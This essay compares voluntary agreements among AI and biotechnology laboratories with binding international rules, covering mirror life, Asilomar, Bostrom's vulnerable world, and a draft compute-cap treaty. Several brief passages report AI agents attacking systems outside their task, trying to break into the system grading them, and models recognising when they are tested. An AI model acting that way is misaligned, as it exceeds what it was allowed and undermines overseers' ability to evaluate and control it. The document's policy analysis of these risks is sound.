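# Voluntary agreements among AI and biotechnology laboratories as an alternative to international mandates

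## Voluntary agreements, mandates and enforcers

Laboratories that work on artificial intelligence (AI) or biotechnology sometimes promise to hold back from work they consider too dangerous. Usually nobody can punish a laboratory that breaks its promise. Some people still think such promises should be the main restraint on dangerous research, because they fear what a body strong enough to compel every laboratory might do. Others expect laboratories to break their promises as soon as keeping them requires a sacrifice, and want binding international rules. A third group wants promises now, backed by national law. Biologists have argued over this since the 1970s. The argument became pressing in AI in September 2026, when the head of a leading AI company publicly called on the industry to slow down.

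### The work at issue

The debate covers one activity in AI and four in biology. The AI activity is the training and release of very capable models by frontier AI companies, the few that train the most capable general models of their time. Anthropic is one of them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption among the dangers. He wrote it after an incident at OpenAI, a rival, in which a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that graded their performance.

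Some biology laboratories do gain-of-function research, in which they deliberately make pathogens more dangerous, usually in the hope of learning how to prevent or withstand a pandemic. *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a book chapter from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, describes a well-known case from 2011, when two laboratories produced a variant of H5N1 bird flu that passed through the air between ferrets. Heritable editing of human embryos raises a different worry, because it changes genes that the resulting person can pass on to children, so a mistake may affect later generations. Synthetic DNA also carries a risk. Manufacturers make it to order from a sequence that the customer sends them, and unless they check the order and the customer's identity (DNA synthesis screening), somebody could buy the parts of a dangerous virus.

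Many of the molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves, and all known organisms build their proteins from one hand and their DNA from the other. A mirror bacterium would reverse the handedness of all these molecules. Phages (viruses that infect bacteria) and other natural predators rely on handedness to attack their prey. In a warning summarised by the genomics institute JCVI, researchers said they think mirror bacteria might escape these predators, spread through ecosystems and expose people, animals and plants to a lasting risk of infection. No such organism exists, but Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, written for the research organisation RAND, estimates that scientists might be able to make one in the next 10 to 30 years.

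An agreement has to say where permitted work ends, but it is not obvious where the dangerous work begins. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) distinguishes mirror life, which replicates itself, from individual mirror-image molecules, which are not a focus of concern although they may carry some risk. Some scientists would stop earlier, at the mirror ribosome, the molecular machine a mirror cell would use to make its proteins. Chemists are already making longer mirror nucleic acids and large working mirror proteins, and a team writing in Think Global Health wants work on the proteins to continue because they may become medicines. A limit that satisfies the chemists may leave only a short step to a mirror organism.

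### Who promises what, and to whom

A voluntary agreement is a promise of restraint that laboratories make jointly or in parallel, and that no authority can punish them for breaking. There are four kinds.

Scientists can declare a moratorium, an agreed stop to a defined kind of work for a set time or until some condition is met. In the standard example, from 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford and colleagues asked other biologists to "voluntarily defer" certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms until a conference could discuss the hazards (Sundaram, 2023, *Existential Risk and Science Governance*). The conference met the next year at Asilomar in California, and "Asilomar" has since become shorthand for scientists governing themselves.

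An industry code is an agreement among companies on a common practice. In 2009 several makers of synthetic DNA founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members screen orders and customers under a shared protocol.

Companies can also make their promises to a government. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page pact provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In December the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The pledges are still voluntary, and according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the auditors have no deadline for finishing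 their work.

The last kind is a company's own published policy. Many frontier AI companies have a safety framework, which sets out which AI capabilities trigger which safeguards. In his September essay, Amodei also commits Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access to the company, even if no rival does the same. Although one company's policy is not strictly an agreement, such policies count here because companies publish them in parallel, often hoping that others will match them.

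The consequences of abandoning a voluntary commitment depend on its form. A company can rewrite its own policy without asking anyone. A firm that leaves an industry code gives up its membership and perhaps some customers, while a company that breaks a promise to a government faces officials who could still legislate. A biologist who ignores a moratorium faces colleagues who referee papers and sit on grant committees. Some of these pressures are strong, but none comes from an authority with a duty to act when somebody breaks the commitment.

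Restraint can also come before any formal agreement. The researchers who first warned about mirror bacteria, several of whom had once hoped to create them, concluded that nobody should do so unless compelling evidence emerged that the danger was not extraordinary. A conference at Asilomar in 2025 produced a similar statement, and UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, said in The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* that he was disappointed that no immediate moratorium had followed. But the team writing in Think Global Health knew of no scientist still working towards mirror life. Scientists appear to have stopped without a formal agreement, which is easier when the goal is decades away and few people were pursuing it.

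### Why restraint is hard to sustain

Suppose several companies could each delay a new model by six months to test it more thoroughly. A company that waits loses sales, and perhaps staff and investors, while the lower risk of an accident benefits everyone, including rivals that did not wait. Each company is therefore best off if the others delay and it does not. If they all reason this way, none of them delays, even though each might have preferred that everyone wait. This is called a collective action problem. Breaking an agreement, or staying out of it, to gain from the restraint of others is called defection.

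Economists would call the lower risk a public good, like a stable climate, because nobody can exclude others from it and one person's benefit leaves no less for anyone else. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, argues that markets may supply too little AI safety because a company pays for its own precautions in full but captures only part of the benefit. Companies, countries and research institutions can all free ride on what others spend.

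Academic biologists mostly compete for discoveries instead of sales, but the competition has the same structure. Berg acknowledged at the time that his proposal would mean postponing and possibly abandoning "certain types of scientifically worthwhile experiments". A researcher who followed the proposal risked having someone else publish first.

The problem is worse in some settings than in others, and cautious companies sometimes gain something from their caution. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which job candidates who choose Anthropic for some responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. He concedes that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. His evidence is his own experience of recruiting, which cannot show which force is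 stronger.

One actor may also gain so much from safety that it will provide it even if the others do not. The economist Mancur Olson called such actors a "privileged group", and Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might do this in AI, for example by enforcing standards that serve their own interests. They also warn that powers acting alone may make the race worse.

Most biologists lose almost nothing today by giving up mirror bacteria, but a company that holds back a frontier model may lose its place in the market. The fact that people kept a promise requiring little sacrifice is therefore weak evidence that they would keep one requiring much more.

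National law does not remove the difficulty, because states compete too. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, an essay on the prospects for regulation, attributes most governments' caution to fear that strict rules would drive innovation to other countries. A government that restrains its own laboratories is then in roughly the same position as the cautious company, accepting a disadvantage while others share the benefit. This is the main reason some people look beyond national law to a treaty.

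Participants also need to verify that others are keeping their promises, which is much harder for some technologies than for others. Nuclear tests are large physical events, and ordinary people have no private reason to handle uranium. Foresight Institute points out that dangerous biology can happen in a small laboratory with general-purpose equipment, and that telling it from harmless work may require observation at the level of molecules. AI lies somewhere in between. Inspectors can examine the specialised chips used for training, but the software is far easier to copy and hide than a bomb.

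### No enforcer, many enforcers, one enforcer

An international mandate is a rule that binds states, and through them laboratories, under a treaty or an international body. A central enforcer is a single authority with the power to inspect, stop and punish every laboratory under its jurisdiction. A mandate can exist without a central enforcer, but people on both sides often argue as though it couldn't, and this confusion accounts for a surprising amount of the dispute.

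Berg's moratorium had no enforcer. The recommendations of the Asilomar conference later formed the basis for much of the regulation of the field in the United States and, broadly, elsewhere, so public bodies took over a job that scientists had begun by themselves. Anyone who cites Asilomar as proof that science needs no outside authority has to say whether they mean the moratorium or the regulation that followed.

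Under a rule with many national enforcers, each state polices the laboratories on its own territory. States may do this independently or because they have promised one another to do so. In the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for example, member states promised not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The convention is a binding international mandate, but it has no inspectorate, which can leave members unsure whether others are complying. Foresight Institute regards the lack of any means to monitor compliance as a serious weakness.

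International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, but the agency has no force of its own. It can report violations to the United Nations Security Council, and any serious punishment is then up to states. The essay in Just Security proposes an AI agency on this model, arguing that industry self-restraint will not preserve prohibitions on, for example, AI that nobody can contain. The essay calls for red lines and reliable enforcement but leaves the decisive choices with states, so its proposal falls far short of world government.

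Some thinkers have proposed a single world enforcer. Bertrand Russell, as Sundaram recalls, thought that a scientific civilisation could escape terrible suffering only under a world government with a monopoly on military force. In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that humanity might discover a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thought that much stronger surveillance and a global authority capable of "decisive action" would be among the few ways to survive such a discovery, but he did not claim that such an authority would be desirable all things considered.

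Foresight Institute's chapter mainly attacks the idea of a world government able to stop every dangerous individual. It argues that such a government would have to watch everyone who came near the technology, and that its failure or capture could be catastrophic. The chapter considers this danger alongside that of technology so cheap that a few people can cause mass destruction. The argument has force against Russell but much less against an agency like the IAEA, which cannot seize or shut down anything.

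The chapter praises the voluntary halt before Asilomar, but for the most dangerous technologies it calls for a system of many enforcers that monitor one another and can jointly overpower any one of them that goes rogue. Whoever builds such a system must solve most of the inspection problems that a treaty body would face.

If a technology becomes so cheap that any small laboratory can misuse it, national enforcers would need to monitor many buildings. A treaty requiring them all to do so might begin to resemble the single authority its supporters say they are not proposing. How close a proposal comes to this depends on the technology, since regulating a few companies with enormous data centres requires much less intrusion than regulating everyone who owns a DNA synthesiser.

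Sundaram objects to treating free science and top-down control as the only options. Funders, journals, professional bodies, training and the culture of a field all steer research, and she would use these influences before turning to a single coercive measure. In Britain, for example, the public research funder UKRI has added mirror biology to its guidance on research that others might misuse. Unlike a signatory to an open letter, a funder can refuse money, but this does not constrain a laboratory that does not need the grant.

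### Three positions

The voluntary view is that agreements among laboratories should be the main restraint on dangerous work. The mandate view is that only binding international rules with inspection can restrain the most dangerous work. The mixed view is that voluntary agreements are a first step and need national law behind them.

The three camps disagree about whether an agreement can hold when members would gain by breaking it. They also interpret the record of biologists' moratoria and AI companies' safety promises differently. In AI, competition law may restrict agreements between rivals to slow down, and it is disputed how far the companies' efforts of 2026 amounted to such an agreement. A few laboratories or individuals who can do the dangerous work but have not joined might matter little, or might undo everyone else's restraint. The camps also disagree about what would happen if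 an agreement failed. Supporters of the voluntary view fear that a frightened public would accept a central enforcer. Their critics reply that governments are most likely to seize emergency powers where nobody has built a limited, lawful system in advance.

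## The case for relying on voluntary agreement

People with opposite views of the danger prefer voluntary agreement among laboratories to a single new authority. Allison Duettmann, Christine Peterson and Mark S. Miller, who wrote the book *Gaming the Future*, think that cheap, powerful technology could end civilisation and that a world government might do the same. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump who was the White House's "AI czar" until March 2026, thinks the fear of AI is overblown.

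### Why 99% might be enough

*Gaming the Future* is the book that contains Foresight Institute's chapter on physical threats. Its argument for voluntary restraint takes up only a few sentences. Spelled out, it runs roughly like this:

1. Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves when they saw a danger, as they did before Asilomar, or worked across hostile borders to contain one, as they did at the Pugwash conferences.
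2. At Asilomar they were agreeing not to create "a danger no one wanted to create", so the agreement only had to coordinate people who already shared an aim.
3. Most laboratories can therefore be expected to keep to voluntary controls. The book's figure is 99%, as an illustration and not an estimate.
4. The 99% have far more knowledge and resources than the 1% who go off the rails, and can help deal with whatever the 1% do.
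5. A central organisation in charge of the problem would weaken that response, because fewer minds would work on it.

The Pugwash conferences grew out of a manifesto by Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell. American, Soviet and other scientists kept meeting through the Cuban Missile Crisis and the Vietnam War, and drafted background work for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. This is decent evidence that scientists can cooperate while their governments are enemies. But the scientists were preparing treaties, so their example mostly supports voluntary cooperation as a route to binding rules.

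The case for voluntary agreement depends largely on the claim that nobody wanted the danger. A laboratory that gains nothing from a dangerous experiment needs only some assurance that others will hold back too, and an agreement can provide it. This is nearly the situation with mirror bacteria, but not with frontier models, because companies want them.

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann (2017), in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, argue that civilisation is already a superintelligence, made up of people and machines and far more intelligent than any individual. In their view, it has no goals of its own, but where people deal with one another voluntarily, it tends, imperfectly, towards changes that benefit some people and make nobody worse off. This is doubtful for dangerous research, because the people whom an escaped pathogen would infect have no say in the laboratory's decision.

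The idea is more convincing in a practical form, such as Robert Reid's proposal for a worldwide network of scientists who would use local knowledge to publish open maps of dangerous pathogens, much like weather maps. *Gaming the Future*, which discusses the proposal, also notes that scientists designed a Covid-19 vaccine within days. However, testing and manufacture took most of a year, and a response only helps if it moves faster than the harm.

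The 99% claim also assumes that harm grows roughly with the number of violators. This assumption would fail if a single violator could do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, considers the possibility of a "recipe for ruin", a simple, inexpensive procedure that a person or small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to cause such damage. He says nobody knows of one today, but he thinks somebody will probably discover one if science continues under its present institutions.

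Nielsen also offers the best reply, which is that whether a recipe is ruinous depends partly on the surroundings. A pathogen that would devastate one population may do little to another that is already immune. The order of inventions also matters, because a defence invented before a weapon may reduce the harm it does. So the 99% could use their head start to make some recipes harmless before anybody tries them. This would fail against what Nielsen calls dominant recipes, which are extremely hard to defend against whatever else people have invented. For the worst of these, he thinks the only protection may be to suppress the branches of science that lead to them.

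Even if the minority stays at 1%, it could also become more dangerous every year just by learning from everyone else. Peterson and colleagues cite Stuxnet, one of the most sophisticated pieces of malicious software of its day, which far less skilled attackers reused once people understood how it worked.

Still, an enforcer would also miss some violators. The same paper points to the illegal drug trade, which has survived decades of government efforts that also caused much corruption, and suggests that secret weapons laboratories could use the same hidden channels. This seems to me the right comparison, and it supports the voluntary view. But the 99% claim still fails for dangers that one violator can unleash, and *Gaming the Future* itself calls for monitoring and enforcement of those, spread over many parties.

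### What laboratories know

People who do dangerous work often learn of its dangers before anyone else can. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed on 30 November 2026 that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough to prompt an emergency review group. An inspector who examined only products on sale could not have found the attack.

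Laboratories may also be better placed to judge where to set limits. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed "common limits" that AI developers would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. He would base the limits partly on perplexity. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) describes this as a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, where a lower score is better. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know which ones. He also expects that by then the main current methods of auditing models will work less well and models will recognise more often that they are being tested.

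Few officials could have written that proposal, but outsiders spotted a problem with it the same day. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Log-perplexity averages a model's "surprise" per token. Suppose two models predict a ten-word sentence equally well, each accumulating 20 units of surprise in total. If one uses ten tokens, it scores 2. If the other uses twenty, it scores 1 and looks much closer to the limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion, and Pachocki did say that the limits should use other measurements too. The problem is fixable, but it shows why competitors shouldn't each measure their own models on their own scale.

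Knowledge inside a company also has to reach someone willing to act on it. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Experts can also be wrong about their own subject. Nielsen recalls Admiral William Leahy, who knew the US Navy's weapons well and insisted, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off.

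A regulator would depend on much the same experts as the laboratories and might hear from them later than the laboratories would. This is a strong reason to have laboratories help write the limits, but a much weaker reason to let them judge their own compliance.

### Speed and borders

Amodei published his first call to slow down on 12 September 2026, and the companies signed the White House accord 17 days later. Stan reports that the companies have since set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. VandeHei and Allen complain that eleven weeks after Amodei's essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. Supporters of voluntary agreement can cite the lack of new laws in their favor, since the companies had at least signed an accord by then.

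The agreement the companies signed, however, was one page long. Companies and governments can agree quickly when they leave the hard parts for later. A fairer test of speed would be how long the companies take to agree on a limit that forces one of them to hold back a model.

A clearer advantage of voluntary agreements is that they are easier to revise. Even Fauchet (2026), who does not trust the industry to police itself, expects in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* that any standard for AI would need revisiting within a year or two. A treaty that many legislatures have to ratify is poorly suited to such frequent revision. But companies can loosen a flexible promise as easily as they can tighten it. They could reduce this risk by letting any member propose a stricter limit at short notice, while requiring public notice and every member's consent for a looser one.

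Laboratories can also make promises across borders without waiting for their governments to negotiate, where those governments allow it. AI laboratories have made little use of this freedom. All six signatories of the White House accord are American companies. Fauchet warns that American guardrails would be symbolic at best if China and Europe followed different rules or none, and the current accord does not address this problem.

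### Many judges instead of one

People often disagree about whether a new technology is dangerous. *Gaming the Future* adapts Nick Bostrom's image of inventions as balls drawn from an urn, where a black ball brings disaster. People may see the same ball as different shades, and it may darken as they handle it. If many people judge a technology independently, someone is more likely to notice it becoming more dangerous and speak up, whereas a single authority's misjudgment could affect everyone.

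Sacks makes a related argument about power. According to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), he wrote in August 2025 that five major American companies were competing vigorously on frontier models and that this made the fear of one dominant model look far-fetched, though he added that this could change. But the rivalry that keeps any one company from dominating also means each would lose ground by waiting.

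Adding decision-makers makes a dangerous action less likely when any of them can veto it, but more likely when any of them can take it alone. *Gaming the Future* describes how Vasili Arkhipov vetoed his submarine captain's decision to launch nuclear weapons at American ships during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Laboratories outside any agreement, however, can each run an experiment without the others' consent. If ten of them each had an independent 10% chance of mistaking a disastrous experiment for a safe one, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be about 65%.

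A voluntary agreement can move laboratories closer to Arkhipov's position. Under Pachocki's proposal, for instance, no participating company would cross the limit on its own judgement before reaching the agreed milestone. The argument from many judges is therefore a good reason to adopt joint limits, provided that companies keep them, but a poor reason to leave each laboratory to its own safety policy.

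### The race to the top

Amodei's "Race to the Top" describes how good practice might spread without any agreement. When a company adopts a practice that attracts recruits, the rivals those recruits turned down adopt it too, almost every time by Amodei's account. Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. Amodei compares this process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody has to organise it. Rivals can also adopt safety techniques that a company publishes, and detailed public analyses of risk can improve outside oversight.

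He admits to a tension in the strategy. A company can do more to raise its rivals' standards when it leads the field, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Anthropic may have to contribute to that acceleration to influence how its rivals behave.

A bigger weakness is that companies can improve their reputations only through what recruits and customers see, and rivals will most readily copy practices that require little sacrifice. A candidate can read a published policy but will rarely learn that a company quietly abandoned a risky training run. Computer security is a discouraging precedent. Peterson and colleagues observe that most of the techniques needed to build largely secure systems have existed since the 1960s and 1970s, yet the industry has not widely adopted them because it would have to rebuild a multi-trillion-dollar ecosystem. As a hopeful comparison, they cite cities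 that gradually strengthen old buildings against earthquakes, but those cities do so through building codes, which are law.

Embedded evaluators are Amodei's best available answer because they could make hidden practices visible. They are also his best example. Anthropic committed to them on its own and has since begun working with them, and the White House accord later recommended similar steps for the whole industry. But the accord followed a series of alarming safety failures and had a president's backing, so it is hard to attribute its recommendation to recruits or customers.

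Anthropic's later decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks would be a better test, because a rival that copied it would make a real sacrifice. Amodei does not expect everyone to follow a company's example. He writes of the rules he now proposes that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

### Sacks's case for agreeing now

In September, Sacks replied to Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman that they were the frontier, so the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was for them to agree not to build it. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also told them to stop asking for an exemption from competition law or an official approval process. In his view, market pressure and product liability (a company's legal responsibility for harm its products cause) already discipline them.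 When the companies signed the accord later that month, he said they were "accepting responsibility".

He objects to an approval process partly because of the time it would take. In a television interview reported in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he said that the United States leads by only six to nine months and could lose that lead under an "FDA for AI", modelled on the agency that approves American medicines. He also regards Amodei's proposed legislation as "regulatory capture", because large laboratories can absorb its fixed costs and small firms cannot.

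Sacks was arguing against national regulation, but his argument applies even more strongly to waiting for an international agreement. A treaty would probably take longer than a statute, and it would need the consent of China, the country he wants to stay ahead of. If a handful of companies can reduce a danger this month, they have little reason to wait for a treaty.

But if every month counts in the race with China, a voluntary slowdown is harmful for the same reason as a compulsory one. Sacks could reply that companies can end a voluntary slowdown as soon as China catches up, whereas a law might hold them back for longer. That flexibility helps if the main danger is losing the lead, but it makes an accident more likely because companies would abandon their restraint just when competition was fiercest.

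Liability doesn't fill the gap either. It is already a form of law, and in the European Union it becomes stricter for standalone software from 9 December 2026. It gives companies a good reason to prevent harms they could afford to pay for, but a company cannot fully compensate the victims of a catastrophe whose damages exceed its assets. Courts also normally act only after the damage is done.

The case for voluntary agreement therefore depends largely on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic", and someone who believes this has little reason to accept the burden of a stronger guarantee. Many in the industry also like the hands-off approach, which costs them the least. ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) describes founders and venture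 capitalists as enthusiastic about it.

Fauchet objects that "voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them", yet he asks the leading AI companies to first reach a shared agreement on limits and how to verify them. He and Sacks agree at least that companies should not wait for a treaty before restraining themselves.

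## The case for binding international rules

The case for binding rules starts from dangers that a single laboratory or person could unleash, which would remain even if 99% of laboratories held back. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) presents the best-known theoretical argument for mandates, although Bostrom does not go as far as recommending the measures that the argument seems to require.

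### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck.

His main example is an alternative history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. In the alternative history, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have asked his colleagues to keep quiet, as he did in reality. But explaining why would spread the secret, and few would listen without an explanation. Even if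 every colleague agreed, a student somewhere would eventually work it out. A voluntary agreement would therefore fail even though everyone in it wanted to avoid the danger.

Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. The semi-anarchic condition has three features. First, states cannot reliably prevent individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everybody condemns. Second, no mechanism reliably gets states to cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Third, people's motives vary widely: many pursue their own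 interests, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom describes four ways in which a technology could make such a world vulnerable:

- Type 1: mass destruction becomes easy enough for individuals or small groups, as with the glass-and-battery bomb.
- Type 2a: a few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have incentives to do so. An example would be a Cold War in which whichever side struck first survived.
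- Type 2b: a great many actors each gain from doing slight damage, which adds up to devastation, as in a much worse version of global warming.
- Type 0: a technology has a hidden risk, and people who are cooperating well go ahead because they have misjudged it.

An inexpensive method for causing a pandemic would be a Type 1 vulnerability. Bostrom suggests that a race to build superintelligent machines could be Type 2a, because the leading developer might have to either launch an unsafe system or lose its lead to a more reckless competitor.

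Persuading more people to behave well does little to reduce Type 1 risk. Nobody knows how many people intent on destruction it would take to devastate civilisation with a new technology. It might be one or many thousands, and Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the number of such people reduces it by only about 0.3 orders of magnitude (the base-10 logarithm of 2). If the uncertainty spans three to six orders of magnitude, the risk falls by roughly 5% to 10%, which matches his estimate. By the same reasoning, raising compliance among laboratories from 99% to 99.5% would halve the number of violators but leave most of the danger.

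Bostrom therefore concludes that a general ability to survive black balls would require two things. For Type 1, states would need policing good enough to intercept nearly anyone who began preparing an act of mass destruction. He imagines an extreme version in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and software alerts an officer to suspicious behaviour. This would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. For Type 2a, the states themselves are the problem, so watching citizens would do little good. The world would need global governance that can make states cooperate even when they have strong reasons not to.

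He does not say that anyone should build these things. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His practical suggestions are much more modest. For example, a few closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA, rather than letting anyone buy a synthesis machine, and some laboratories could check the backgrounds of their staff.

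Supporters of mandates sometimes read too much into Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". Bostrom asks what would protect humanity against any dangerous technology it might invent, and a particular danger may require much less. His argument gives a good reason to want binding rules between states for frontier AI, where governments would have only a few companies to monitor. For cheap biological weapons, it leads to universal surveillance, which is far more intrusive. People who reject that have to accept some risk or find a defence against the weapons.

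In *Planet in Peril*, the historian Michael Bess (2022) argues that competition between nations has defeated attempts to restrain the most powerful technologies, and that countries should gradually build a system of collective security over the next century. He points out that Western European states went from the ruins of a world war to a partial union under the Maastricht Treaty in about four decades. That is encouraging for international cooperation in general, but AI companies are working to a much shorter timetable.

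### A draft treaty on superintelligence

Some advocates have written out what a mandate for AI would contain. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote a far more detailed one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which also appears in the 2026 proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). They think superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could well cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. They want states to prevent anyone from building it until the technology can be made safe, which may take decades.

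The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations used, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). States would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit its code and data in advance, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no approval. The ceiling is low compared with past training runs. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) mentions an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. People could keep using existing models.

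Inspectors would enforce the limit by tracking AI chips, which are expensive, specialised and nearly all supplied through a few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC makes them on machines that only ASML produces. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each state would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s running at full speed need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so anyone who tried to cheat with a cluster below the chip limit would make slow progress.

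This works only while training stays inefficient. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen threefold every year. At that rate, one chip could do the work of sixteen after about two and a half years, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make such monitoring conceivable.

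Delay weakens the scheme for the same reason. The thresholds are based on the algorithms of mid-2025. If algorithms have kept improving at the same rate, a developer who stayed just within the ceiling at the end of 2026 could build a model that would have needed four or five times as much computing in mid-2025, roughly equivalent to DeepSeek-R1. The paper also warns that once somebody has trained an AI that can do much of the work of AI research, governments will have to control how people use models as well as how they train them.

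The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, which other powers might later join. A technical body under the council would track chips and could pause a worrying training run. In an emergency, its director could immediately change the thresholds for up to 30 days without the council's approval. This partly answers the complaint that treaties can't be revised quickly enough to keep up with AI.

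States, rather than the technical body, would enforce the agreement. They would punish violators on their own territory, and against other states they could use sanctions and, as a last resort, "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks and military strikes on AI facilities. They could take these actions even against countries that had never signed. A state that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues want the agreement to apply globally because they think a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They think a pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

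The draft creates many enforcers, two of them much more powerful than the rest. This avoids a world government but leaves a gap in inspections. A short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspected site needs consensus in the Executive Council, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. These inspections are modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. Under the draft, the two countries would have to rely on their own intelligence services and on whistleblowers to catch each other's violations, and then on threats to stop them.

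The authors acknowledge that under the treaty the world would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Some provisions could help authoritarian governments, although the authors think an unrestrained race would help them more. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and concede that the political will for the treaty does not exist. They think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify accepting these drawbacks. Someone who thinks the chance is one in ten thousand could reasonably find the same treaty deeply wrong.

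Martin and Kelly (2026) maintain in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development of frontier AI in ways that others can verify and independently audit.

### How earlier treaties have done

Advocates of an AI treaty often cite arms control as precedent. The draft's commentary notes that a precedent shows a measure is politically possible, but not that it will be effective. Critics who judge voluntary agreements by how often laboratories break them should judge mandates the same way.

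The Biological Weapons Convention is the worst case of an agreement without inspections. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and soon afterwards expanded a secret weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, which turned anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992, under Boris Yeltsin. Until then, other governments could suspect the Soviet Union but had no routine way to check. States later spent years negotiating an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets.

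The convention was legally binding, but in practice each government relied on the others' word. Its failure is good evidence against mandates without verification, and at least as strong evidence against voluntary agreements, because a laboratory's promise is neither inspected nor legally binding.

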